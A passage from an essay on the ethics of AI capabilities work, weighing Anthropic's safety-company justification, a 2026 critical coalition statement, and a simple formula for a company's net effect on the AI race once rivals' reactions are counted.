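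Shah did not recognise these incentives from working at the Center for Human-Compatible AI or on DeepMind's alignment team. Shah predicted that many alignment researchers would instead mention discomfort at contributing to a problem that could end humanity, peer pressure to work on safety, enjoyment of philosophical or mathematical puzzles, and a wish to do something meaningful. Shah also thought people had tried much harder to persuade alignment researchers to be cautious than to persuade them to advance capabilities. Conjecture replied that alignment researchers also live in a wider world that rewards capabilities. Shah would have accepted a narrower claim, that researchers in communities where capabilities work has high status should worry about bias.

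They may both be right about the people they know. Someone on a safety team can lose friends over a capabilities paper, while someone at a company that sells AI may get a bonus for it.

Shah's most useful reply is that the replacement argument shows only that the harm is small. Even a small harm needs some offsetting benefit, so nobody could reasonably use the argument to defend pure capabilities work. Taking the place of someone else is a benefit in itself only in a case like George's, where he keeps out a person who would do worse.

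### Companies founded for safety

Anthropic justifies its existence with an argument much like the older chemist's. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it describes developing a technology it considers potentially very dangerous as "a calculated bet". Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, companies focused on safety should be at the front rather than less careful developers.

But the weapons laboratory had one post, and by taking it George would have kept someone else out. When former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, OpenAI hired other people and carried on. Anthropic became an additional competitor, so it needs to show that it does enough good in other ways to make up for any acceleration it causes.

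Anthropic tried to do this in its February 2026 risk report. It believes that only a leading company can make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to adopt, and that governments take its warnings more seriously because it builds some of the most capable models. It also puts extra effort into uses such as medicine and education. But it admits it may be helping other developers. They can train on its models' answers or work out its methods, and its commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry.

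Anthropic isn't sure whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster development leaves less time for research and regulation, but it might help democracies keep their lead, or bring very advanced AI while there is less computing hardware than there could be later. The company concluded that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test". It called the acceleration difficult to analyse and gave no estimate of its size.

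On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety and a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and accused it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported the organisers' objections that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and that in February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include Soares, the RLHF researcher Geoffrey Irving, Conjecture's former head Connor Leahy, and the philosophers Railton and Kutz.

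The signatories don't discuss what would happen if Anthropic stopped, so they haven't shown that its bet is a bad one. But some of their charges don't depend on what would happen. If a company uses a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges, it misleads them whether or not a rival would have built the same models.

Conjecture's point about motives applies strongly here. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public the day after the statement appeared, so it had a lot to lose by deciding that its work failed the test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) thinks Anthropic obviously can't be objective about this, but sees some merit in its claims to have done good, for example by delaying the release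 of a powerful model and supporting state safety laws. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said on resigning from Anthropic in September that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026).

Critics also blame safety-minded people for starting much of the AI race. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year, and some of its staff later left to start Anthropic. Each group could reasonably say that powerful AI was coming anyway, and each made that more likely to be true by the time the next group said it. If we count founding these companies as capabilities work, the safety community has produced far more than 1% of capabilities progress. Google might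 have built powerful AI without them, since it already had the researchers and chips and would soon have the transformer. But it had less reason to hurry while it had no close competitors.

### When rivals react

In 2023, another commenter on Conjecture's post thought OpenAI was probably making AI more dangerous on balance, but that Anthropic's expected effect was good because it sped up AI much less and had a more credible case that it would be safer than other developers. Even so, the commenter felt too uneasy about Anthropic's plan to take part in it. By August 2026, Zvi thought Anthropic probably had the most capable models in the world, so people could no longer defend it as too small to speed up AI much.

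The baseline also depends on the size of the actor. Someone with a single paper can usually assume that other people won't change their plans before reading it, but a leading company can't treat its rivals' plans as fixed, because they decide how fast to go partly by watching it.

Suppose a company makes 10 units of capabilities progress a year. If it stopped, rivals might take over its customers, staff and chips and make 8 extra units, so its net effect is only 2. Now suppose none of this happens, but fear of falling behind the company pushes its rivals to make 3 units more than they otherwise would. If the company stopped, the field would lose those 3 as well as its own 10. Its net effect is 13, which is more than its gross effect. In general,

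net effect = own progress − progress that rivals would take over + progress that the company provokes

If both things happen, the net effect is 10 − 8 + 3, or 5. The earlier displacement formula, which economists use for oil, leaves out the last term because oil producers don't normally pump more for fear of falling behind one another.

Nobody has measured the last two terms for AI companies. Zvi thinks that being behind has clearly had a large effect on OpenAI. But Anthropic's competitors would surely buy its chips, which would be very useful to them. The first term also depends on how good the company's models are. A company far behind the leaders could close without anyone reacting, but if the leader slowed down, the others would have less to catch up with.

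Safety promises can break down in a similar way, as Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes. A company that holds back alone may fall behind without reducing the overall risk much. But if it loosens its commitments, it speeds up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen theirs further. Each company can then justify this by the others' behaviour, which is partly a response to its own.

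In August 2026 it became harder to assume that everyone else would go ahead. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic had no plans to release its own Model 2, but was using it heavily for coding and other internal work. One person told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first if everybody else slowed down and it didn't commit to an internal pause. A company in that position can't justify its speed by what its rivals would do, because it would be ahead of rivals that had slowed down.

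Anthropic accepts part of this argument. According to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, in June 2026 the company called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes a company that puts safety before speed from a field with processes to prevent a race to the bottom. Those processes would change the baseline. If the leading companies agreed to stop together and could verify that the others had stopped, none of them could say that someone else would do the work anyway. A company large enough to help bring about such an agreement should therefore include the chance of reaching one when it estimates what would happen if it stopped racing.
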